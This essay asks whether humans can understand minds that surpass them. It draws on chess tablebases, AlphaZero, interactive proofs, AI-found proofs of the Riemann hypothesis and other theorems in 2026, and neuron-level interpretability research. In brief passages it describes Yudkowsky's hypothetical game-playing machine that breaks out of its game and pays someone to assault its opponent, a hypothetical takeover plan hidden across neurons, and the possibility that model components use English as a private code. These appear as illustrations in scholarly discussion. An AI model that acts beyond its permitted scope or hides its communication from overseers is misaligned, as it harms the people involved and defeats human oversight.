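Bostrom's forecast of an expanding sphere has a similar exception. The forecast is reasonable for any mind that could serve its goal better with more matter, and many goals are like that. But a mind that cared only about one garden would have little reason to expand, except perhaps to protect the garden.

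Even where different goals do lead to the same means, the forecast is vague. "It will acquire energy" could mean buying electricity, stealing it, or drawing energy from something we wouldn't recognise as a source.

### What chess supplies

To forecast the result of a chess game, we need to know what the players want and what counts as getting it. Everyone knows that chess players want to win, and anyone who has learned the rules can recognise checkmate. In principle, we could sort every possible final position into wins, draws and losses for Kasparov before the game begins. "Kasparov will win" then means that the game will end in one of the positions sorted as wins.

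Yampolskiy notes that we may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Even if we were certain that a superintelligence with this goal would succeed, we couldn't tell which possible futures would count as success unless we knew what it considers better. We could predict only that the future will be good by the superintelligence's own standards, which rules out almost nothing.

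People might try to infer the mind's goal from its past actions. Contributors to Arbital suggest looking for a compact description of the results of those actions and expecting similar results in future. But several goals can fit the same record. If a man drives to the airport every Friday for a year, he may be collecting his wife, or he may like the restaurant there. Both explanations predict the same trip each week, but they predict different trips if her plane lands at another airport.

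Ability is also hard to judge without knowing the goal. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a poor player trying to win or an excellent player trying to lose. We normally assume the first only because we know that chess players want to win.

The rules of chess also limit what the players can do. Yudkowsky observes that a beginner can't foresee a chess program's moves but can be sure that it won't reach out and upset the board. He then imagines a noughts-and-crosses machine that finds a way to use some of its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Someone who had predicted a draw would have been right if the machine could only make moves in the game.

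In his 1998 replies, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that they could state and whose success they could objectively measure. He granted that Nielsen had found some clear exceptions. Apart from those, forecasts about a superior mind are safest for goals of this kind. If we ask a superintelligence to prove a particular theorem, for example, we have stated exactly what we want, and a computer can check the proof. But however sure we were of its ability, we would know very little about what we would get if we asked for a fairer society, because we wouldn't have said precisely what we want or how anyone would measure it.

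## What have people been able to learn from machines that already surpass them?

Machines already outperform every human at some tasks with goals that people can state exactly and check, such as winning at chess or proving a particular theorem. Chess players have been trying to learn from such machines for decades, but most mathematicians have been trying for only a few months. No machine is better than us at everything yet, but these attempts are the closest we have come to testing whether people could follow a superior mind.

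### Perfect chess without a plan

An endgame tablebase is a database of chess positions with only a few pieces left. For each position, it gives the result with perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it. A computer builds the database backwards. It starts with every checkmate, then finds every position from which White can deliver one of those mates, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position of that kind, and so on until it finds no more. By 2005, programmers had covered all positions with up to six pieces, including the kings, and they later covered those with seven.

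In one seven-piece chess ending, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, whereas a typical game lasts about 40. Experts who play through such long wins can't say what most of the moves are for. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé compared following one win of more than 200 moves to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster would understand it no better than a beginner.

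Anyone who doubts a tablebase move can try a different one and look up the result. But players lack a plan, such as "trap the king in the corner, then bring up the knight", that would let them find the moves themselves, and such a plan may not exist. A tablebase contains only results, so people who fail to understand it aren't failing to follow anyone's reasoning. If the winning moves follow no pattern, a superintelligence would have no short explanation of them either.

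People have sometimes learned from machines that surpass them. Chess books treated queen against rook as a fairly easy win until the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a complete table for it. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Thompson's machine, which defended with moves that no human would have chosen. Browne failed to win within 50 moves, the point at which a player can claim a draw if nobody has captured a piece or moved a pawn. He studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

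### Ideas from AlphaZero

A program that plays whole games can't store every position, so it has to rely on general patterns, and people may be able to learn those. AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, surpassed all humans at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

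AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for lines of play the program preferred with those for lines it considered and rejected. They looked for weighted combinations of the numbers that were consistently higher in the preferred lines, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same type. They also discarded concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games, since those were probably not new.

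The four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a fresh set of positions, and all of them improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that no human had, but that people can learn it.

Four players are a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn.

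It also leaves open what the grandmasters had learned. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words, and they could have found the right moves without being able to say why those moves were right. Mathematicians can define a tesseract without having an intuitive feel for it, whereas the grandmasters may have had a feel for something that nobody could define.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and professionals soon began studying with similar programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and those new moves became more likely to be good.

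Some of what professionals learned from these programs was surely imitation, since a player can memorise the opening a program plays most often without knowing why it works. But a memorised opening is little help once the opponent makes an unexpected move, so players who made better decisions in new situations must have learned something more general, even if they couldn't have explained it to a beginner.

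### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians can ask a machine for a proof, which gives them more than a good move in a game. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* points out that for most of history, convincing people that a theorem was true meant explaining why. Only someone who followed the reasoning could check the proof.

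Proof checkers let people check a proof without following every step themselves. In Lean, the most widely used, a person or an AI model writes the proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel tests each step against basic rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the theorem they wanted proved.

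Sometimes a checker can verify a claim without a proof. In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to verify that two graphs differ in structure by questioning someone who knows the answer. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. With 50 points there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to rename them, which is too many to try.

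Suppose a superior mind tells us that graphs A and B have different structures, and we have no idea whether this is true. We can test the claim like this:

1. We secretly toss a coin to choose A or B.
2. We rename the points of the chosen graph at random and show the mind the result.
3. The mind tells us which graph we started with.

If A and B differ in structure, the renamed graph matches only one of them, and a sufficiently capable mind will always know which. If they have the same structure, the renamed graph could equally well have come from either, so any mind, however clever, can only guess and will be right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

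So after 20 correct answers we can be almost certain that the graphs differ, although we couldn't have worked this out ourselves and still can't say how they differ. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that more elaborate questioning can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Such problems include working out who wins from a given position in many board games, if the number of moves is reasonably limited. A superior mind could therefore convince us that White has a forced win without making us any better at playing White.

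### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, mathematicians were in nearly this position with the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis.

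Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the next day that the proof was valid and proved the right statement. But Alpöge didn't fully understand the proof. He had chosen the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admitted in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude worked out might make no sense.

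Because hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, many mathematicians wanted a proof only for the explanation it would give. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Hindustan Times reports that he compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books and doesn't claim to have written it.

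The work has gone quickly. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describe the versions that appeared in the first two weeks.

| Version | Length | State |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Complete |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues' readable Lean code | About 300,000 lines | Complete |
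| Their compact Lean code | About 76,000 lines | Complete |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account in ordinary mathematical language | 1,687 pages | No full human review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | No full human review |
| Michael Rubinstein's account | 265 pages | Some intermediate results still unproved |
| Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | Leaves out the hardest part |

Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to read the original code, but only 21 hours to read the compact version, which Sernau's team at Anthropic published after five days. So the length of the first proof was a poor guide to how long a proof had to be. Alpöge himself called his code "full of garbage". Short code isn't necessarily clear, though, so Sernau's team made the longer version, with 300,000 lines, for people who want to follow the reasoning.

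Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by something very large but can't be very large themselves. As a simple example of how this conflict can be useful, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 must be 0. The actual argument applies this kind of reasoning to elliptic curves and theta functions. Both are difficult subjects, but mathematicians have studied them since the nineteenth century.

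In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge describing the step that impressed him most. The proof links a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and someone had to choose the chain's length. Claude suggested √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He hadn't thought of the answer, but once he saw it, it seemed like the only possible one.

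Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, approached the proof differently. She describes a running total based on the prime numbers and samples it only at the fourth powers: 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The sample at *j*⁴ is counted 4*j*³ times, which for large *j* is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so each sample also represents the numbers between it and the next. Holtz proves that if the sampled total stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because even one zero off the line would make the total swing above it.

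A specialist can follow all of that in an afternoon. But MeteoWeb explains that the note doesn't prove the hardest part, which is that the total stays below the ceiling. Holtz relies on the Lean proof for that. She also had help from ChatGPT in explaining the result, which another company's AI had helped to find.

By early December, people understood the strategy and many of the pieces, but probably nobody understood the whole argument. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, a sceptical essay, says that Fields medallists are "starting to understand" it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας* (2026), a statement from the body that offers a million dollars for a solution, predicts that reaching full human understanding will be arduous.

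### Who follows the other proofs?

People have got furthest with an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town, given a list of possible cables and the cost of each. For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether a method without random choices could do this in time proportional to the size of the network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method.

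In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes three authors' account of their work on an argument whose main ideas came entirely from an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The authors verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. It is hard to simplify an argument without understanding it, so at least three people presumably understand this one, although none of them came up with its main ideas.

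In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random data. David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the conjecture. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct, and that a group of leading researchers had explained the result.

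Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that four Stanford researchers read the proof and called it an enormous result. They had proved a special case in August, which prepared them to follow the proof, and they know more about it than the man who posed the problem. Mathematicians have long divided up their understanding like this. About a hundred people contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, a human proof of more than 10,000 pages, and most mathematicians who use it take nearly all of it on trust.

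The question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, was whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. OpenAI published a solution in September. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper on the harder case, in which nothing pushes the fluid from outside. They credited the general approach behind their earlier work on blowup to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing flows that blow up under an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute had hoped in September that people would come to understand the new ideas, and in December it said it was pleased to see this happening.

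With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were sure that the argument was right before they knew what it was. An earlier result about fluids had the opposite problem. In 2022, after a decade of research, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved blowup for a version of the simpler Euler equations. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof 'Blows Up' Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) describes how the proof's heavy use of computers made it hard for other people to verify, so Chen and Hou's colleagues weren't yet sure it was right, even though the two knew what their argument was.

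### Hard to find, easier to follow

Human mathematicians are used to following proofs they couldn't have found. In 2019 Hao Huang gave a very short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, on which other researchers had spent years. Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, estimated that the proof had been hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder to find than to understand completely. A reader can skip the many wrong approaches that someone searching for a proof has to try.

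Following a discovery is usually easier than making it, so people have a good chance of learning from a mind far better than theirs at finding things, though this isn't guaranteed. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they had to examine nearly 2,000 cases. Two decades later, another team reduced this to 633, still far too many to check comfortably by hand. That team simplified the proof a good deal but didn't find a short reason why it works.

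A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 may be harder to absorb than any of those above. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many problems are hard to compute. Aaronson (2026) wrote in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*, that it was one of 372 major results the company had published in a single day, and that people seemed to have understood almost none of them. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, read the paper that night and called a central construction "some alien craziness".

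Her other complaints were more ordinary. The paper was badly written, cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied. She needed the AI model Astra to collect claims scattered through the text before she could make sense of one part. She also suspected that there might be a proof with a more natural construction. An expert's bewilderment on the first evening is very weak evidence of a permanent limit on human understanding, particularly when she can already say what bothers her and what she would prefer.

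Other mathematicians have built on AI results within weeks. In August 2026, while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude instead proved that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros are on the critical line and simple, meaning that no two coincide. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of the finding and recommended that a human number theorist check it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof of the result, from September, and Knausgård's improvement to 67.35 per cent, from October.

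The improvement is tiny, but reproving a theorem in a new way usually takes some understanding of why it is true. Whose understanding that is is getting harder to know, because so many mathematicians now work with AI. In *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), for instance, the author had the idea, the model GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first proof, and the author then improved it.

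The number of results may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one. If three specialists needed two months to digest each of OpenAI's 372 results, the whole batch would take 186 years of one person's work. A large profession could manage that, but not if such batches arrived every month. If they did, mathematicians could understand any result they chose and still leave most of them unread.

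### Are these the easy cases?

So far, people have learned fairly well from machines that surpass them, but those machines were answering human questions. Every theorem above settles a problem that people had already stated in their own terms, and OpenAI published its 372 results on the advice of distinguished human mathematicians. A truth that no human could state would never have appeared on such a list, and if a machine had produced one, people would probably have taken it for a mistake.

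The systems also learned from human writing, and a model trained on most published mathematics will tend to use published methods. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had "toyed with" but hadn't managed to put together. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another famous conjecture on the same day in November. Aaronson thought the methods looked similar, and both proofs ended with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Diagonalization is also used to prove that the real numbers can't be put in a numbered list.

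There is also a selection effect in the other direction, because famous open problems are the ones that human ideas have failed to solve, often for a century or more. If people lacked some important mathematical concept, its absence ought to show in these problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas.

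Rubinstein's outline suggests that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended, at least in large part, on a new connection between areas people already knew. People can learn such a connection, which makes the proof better evidence for human understanding than an easier theorem would have been. The evidence is also stronger because nobody picked the example after seeing the result. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easier for it. The Riemann hypothesis, in contrast, was the problem people had most often named in advance.

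However, it is too early to be confident about what the proof contains. Keating's first impression was that the proof used something "completely different" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Soon after the announcement, Understanding AI judged that it was too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Any unfamiliar idea would also most likely be in the part that Holtz leaves to Lean.

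AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it partly avoids the problem of training on human data. Grandmasters could still learn some of the concepts it developed, which is mildly encouraging. But people invented chess, and the researchers filtered out concepts that failed a teachability test, including those that would have tested human understanding most severely.

A fairer test would let machines choose their own questions, then count how many of a random sample of their results specialists could follow after a few years of trying. Nobody has done this. Tablebases are the nearest substitute because they cover every position with a given number of pieces, including those that players don't find interesting. Players can explain many of the short wins but hardly any of the longest. A machine that reported whatever it found might leave us with many results like the longest wins, which we could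 check and use but not explain. We might never find out whether the machine could explain them either.

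## Do AI systems use concepts that people lack?

Unlike a tablebase, a neural network works out each answer in steps, and researchers can record every number it computes along the way. If an AI system uses concepts that people lack, those numbers should contain some trace of them.

### How researchers read a network

A neural network consists of simulated neurons arranged in layers. For each input, every neuron computes one number, its activation, from activations in earlier layers. During training, a computer adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network does its task well. Engineers do not decide what any neuron will stand for. An internal representation is a pattern of activations that reliably occurs with something, such as a topic or a grammatical form, and that the network uses to compute its output.

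One way to find such a pattern is with a linear probe, which *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains using a network of only three neurons. A researcher runs the network on texts about cats in various contexts and averages each neuron's activations, getting 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, she can multiply its three activations by these averages and add the results. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or 0.665. One with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.08, so it is probably not about cats.

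A high score shows that the pattern accompanies cats, but the network might not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic strengthened a pattern in its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought the bridge into its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the change.

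Researchers can mislabel the patterns they find inside AI systems. They once thought one pattern meant "God", but patterns like it turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text in general, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection to either.

### Representations without a human counterpart

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) whether some of these patterns stand for things that people have no concept of. They call a pattern a xeno-representation if it represents a distinction that the model uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. A model could be far more capable than us, or have goals we dislike, without having any xeno-representations.

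The definition does not distinguish between concepts that nobody has thought of yet, such as curved space-time in Newton's day, and concepts that no human could ever acquire. Pierucci and colleagues introduce xeno-representations as the second kind, but they also hope that researchers will eventually understand some of them, which would mean that those were never ineffable in principle.

The paper's most useful distinction is between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, measure it and change it with predictable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say what it stands for. Similarly, biologists have found that sperm whale calls vary systematically in features such as rhythm and tempo, but much of what the calls do is still unknown.

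The paper proposes three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure again and again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it alters the model's computation or behaviour. Random changes of similar size provide a comparison, since almost any large disturbance alters the output somehow.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

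Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of an AI system using a concept that people lack, and they describe their examples as hypothetical. In one, the same pattern in a model responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. "An expectation turns out to be wrong" roughly covers all four, but the model might be representing something more exact. In another, a pattern makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*, which would be a very odd thing for a model to represent but is something anyone can understand.

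No one has confirmed that an AI system uses a concept people lack, but this may mean little, because interpretability researchers usually start with a human concept and look for it in the model. For example, before a probe can learn to detect text about cats, someone has to sort the texts into those about cats and those about other things. The probe therefore can't discover a category that nobody thought of. This is a fair criticism of the evidence that models use human concepts, but it gives no reason to believe that they have others.

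Similarly, the third criterion can't distinguish a concept people lack from one they haven't yet thought to try.

### Room for distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that there are more possible distinctions inside a network than people can describe. If activations were continuous, this would be much the same as the argument that there are more facts than sentences. But a real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of possible states, *N*. A distinction sorts those states into two groups. Each state can go into either group, so there are 2^*N* possible distinctions.

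Three neurons that are each either on or off have 8 possible states, and there are 2⁸, or 256, yes-or-no distinctions among those states. One is whether the first neuron is on. Another separates two arbitrarily chosen states from the other six. With ten neurons, there are 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ distinctions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The number of distinctions available to a network gives no evidence that it uses any that people lack. A panel of ten light switches has exactly as many, and nobody thinks it has concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained network uses.

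Counting every possible distinction also greatly exaggerates how many a network could use. Specifying an arbitrary distinction between two groups of states takes one bit per state, to record which group it belongs to. A hundred on-or-off neurons have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights contains only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it could not store even one typical distinction of this kind. It can use only distinctions that follow from a much shorter rule, which its weights already contain.

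People can, in principle, write down a complete description of anything a network represents, but a description made up of a trillion numbers would explain nothing to a reader. Whether people can understand what a network represents depends on whether there is usually a shorter description in terms they know.

### The cat-and-car neuron

For years, many individual neurons seemed to match no single human concept. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as one of many neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network to separate the concepts.

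Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. He had gone back to the cat and car images to look for a single thing they might have in common, and found a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

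This case shows why an uninterpreted pattern is weak evidence of an alien concept. Experts could locate and measure the neuron but could not satisfactorily explain what it did, even though the concept they had failed to identify is one that small children have.

Cammarata also estimated how common understandable neurons are in the language model Qwen3-32B. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90 per cent of the halves had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related jobs, leaving 2 to 4 per cent that he and his colleagues don't yet understand. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

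In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with 90 per cent, because GPT-2 XL is an older model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has now re-examined a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons and thinks about 70 per cent have one main meaning. The increase from 1.7 per cent is still very large, though some of it may come from a more generous standard.

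Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too generous, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts the later meanings as offshoots of the first, but someone else could reasonably call them separate. This dispute doesn't much affect the question of alien concepts, because people understand all three meanings however they are counted.

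Some neurons represent things that no single English word names. One tracks the feeling of being in the right when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, which most readers will recognise. Another neuron, in a more advanced model, responded mainly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. The strings were encoded web addresses containing "pr" words, and the Bengali also fitted the pattern once Cammarata translated it. The model recognised the pattern in forms that most people can't read, but the pattern itself was familiar.

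### Testing the descriptions

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier researchers had asked what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

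They also studied how models recall facts, and found that the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which had suggested that facts were spread across them in an unreadable way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give another reason to return to studying neurons. They found that neurons gave as compact an account of how a model reaches an answer as learned features did, although researchers had assumed that a compact account would require learned features.

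The best evidence that people aren't just reading familiar meanings into neurons is that descriptions of neurons can predict what makes them fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents experimented on a model's neurons and described each one in ordinary language. A second AI model, given only a description, could tell random text apart from passages that would make the neuron fire with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

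In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this method could repair. The descriptions capture a lot of what the neurons do, but they miss some of it. The missing part might involve concepts we lack, but an English phrase is also an imprecise way to specify how strongly a neuron activates on every word in a text.

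These studies partly avoid the bias that Pierucci and colleagues complain about, because the researchers started with the model's own neurons and then looked for descriptions, rather than deciding in advance which concepts to find. But they still judged success by whether a description in human language worked. If a neuron represented something slightly different from any human concept, the nearest human concept might predict its behaviour well enough to be accepted as correct.

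Even with a perfect description of every neuron, Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of a network, because neurons may do something together that nobody could guess from their separate meanings. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A network, like the trillion-step proof, could be very hard to understand as a whole even if every part is easy to understand.

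### Turning activations into sentences

Some tools translate larger patterns of activity directly into language. A natural language autoencoder, as Pierucci and colleagues describe it, turns a model's activations into text and then reconstructs the activations from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the text must have preserved.

The quality of the reconstruction may not measure how much of a model's thinking people can't put into words, because a poor reconstruction could also result from a description that was too short. If someone describes a living room over the telephone and a friend paints it, the painting may show the wrong shade of green on the sofa only because the description wasn't detailed enough. To show that something was untranslatable in principle, researchers would have to find information that stayed missing however long and detailed the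 text became.

A good reconstruction isn't conclusive either, because the two halves of the system could, in principle, learn to use English words as a private code. The text would look readable and carry the information, but a human reader would misunderstand it. Researchers therefore need to check that the sentences are true of the model, for instance by changing its activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the sentences imply.

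Another tool, the Jacobian lens, is used to look for activity that makes particular words more likely later in the model's output. Its developers call the set of representations they can put into words this way "J-space". J-space is only part of what goes on inside a model, but the rest doesn't necessarily involve concepts that people lack. People can't report how they keep their balance, for example, but physiologists can explain it in ordinary concepts.

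### Do separate networks find the same concepts?

If separately trained networks end up with the same representations, those representations probably reflect something about the world or the training data, not just accidents of one network. Pierucci and colleagues describe a dispute over how much networks converge in this way. Huh and colleagues' "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that models tend towards one shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

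Gröger, Wen and Brbić objected that the size of the models affects the usual measures of similarity. After correcting for this, they found much weaker evidence that the overall arrangements match. They still found that models place the same things close to one another, so they called their alternative the "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis". Similarly, two people drawing a town from memory might both put the bakery next to the bank, but put the two buildings on different sides of town.

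Stronger convergence might make AI easier for people to understand. If reality pushes all capable minds towards the same concepts, it has presumably pushed human minds too. Minsky argued that useful simple ideas are rare, which also suggests that different minds will share concepts. Another proposal is that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains.

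Two networks could converge on a concept that no human has. Many bat species share a sense of sonar, but that doesn't help us imagine it. Engineers have built electronic noses, which respond to chemicals with patterns of electrical signals. If several networks trained on those signals all learned to sort smells in the same way, people might still have no words for the groups. A match between a network and human brain activity wouldn't show that people have the concept either, since a brain does a great deal that its owner has no concept of.

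Language models are also a poor test of whether minds in the same world must develop similar concepts, because the models learn from much the same human writing. That shared training may be the only reason their concepts are similar. It would be a reason to expect familiar concepts in today's models, but not in a future system that learned mostly from its own experiments.

### Alien contents in English sentences

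*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) uses a thought experiment to show how an AI system's outputs could mean something that nothing in our languages means. People in a town have started dying younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system analyzes medical records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. The examples it gives of this factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease without a name, but it might also cut across all our categories, so that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

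In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks this example is less alien than it looks. He compares it to "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. No one would normally group things this way, but the word works like any other adjective. Most of the 2^*N* distinctions inside a network are far more arbitrary than grue. Such a category might be too complicated for anyone to learn in practice, but it wouldn't need a new kind of language.

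Cappelen and Dever's other examples are more extreme. An AI system that draws maps might keep redesigning its methods until distance on the page stood for some mixture of space, time and politics, and no person could recognise the result as a map. Even a system that writes perfect English might not mean by it what we do. When a credit-scoring program prints "Lucie is high risk", the words alone don't guarantee that it means Lucie is high risk. A language model's sentences might express something that is neither true nor false, such as a rule for adjusting probabilities.

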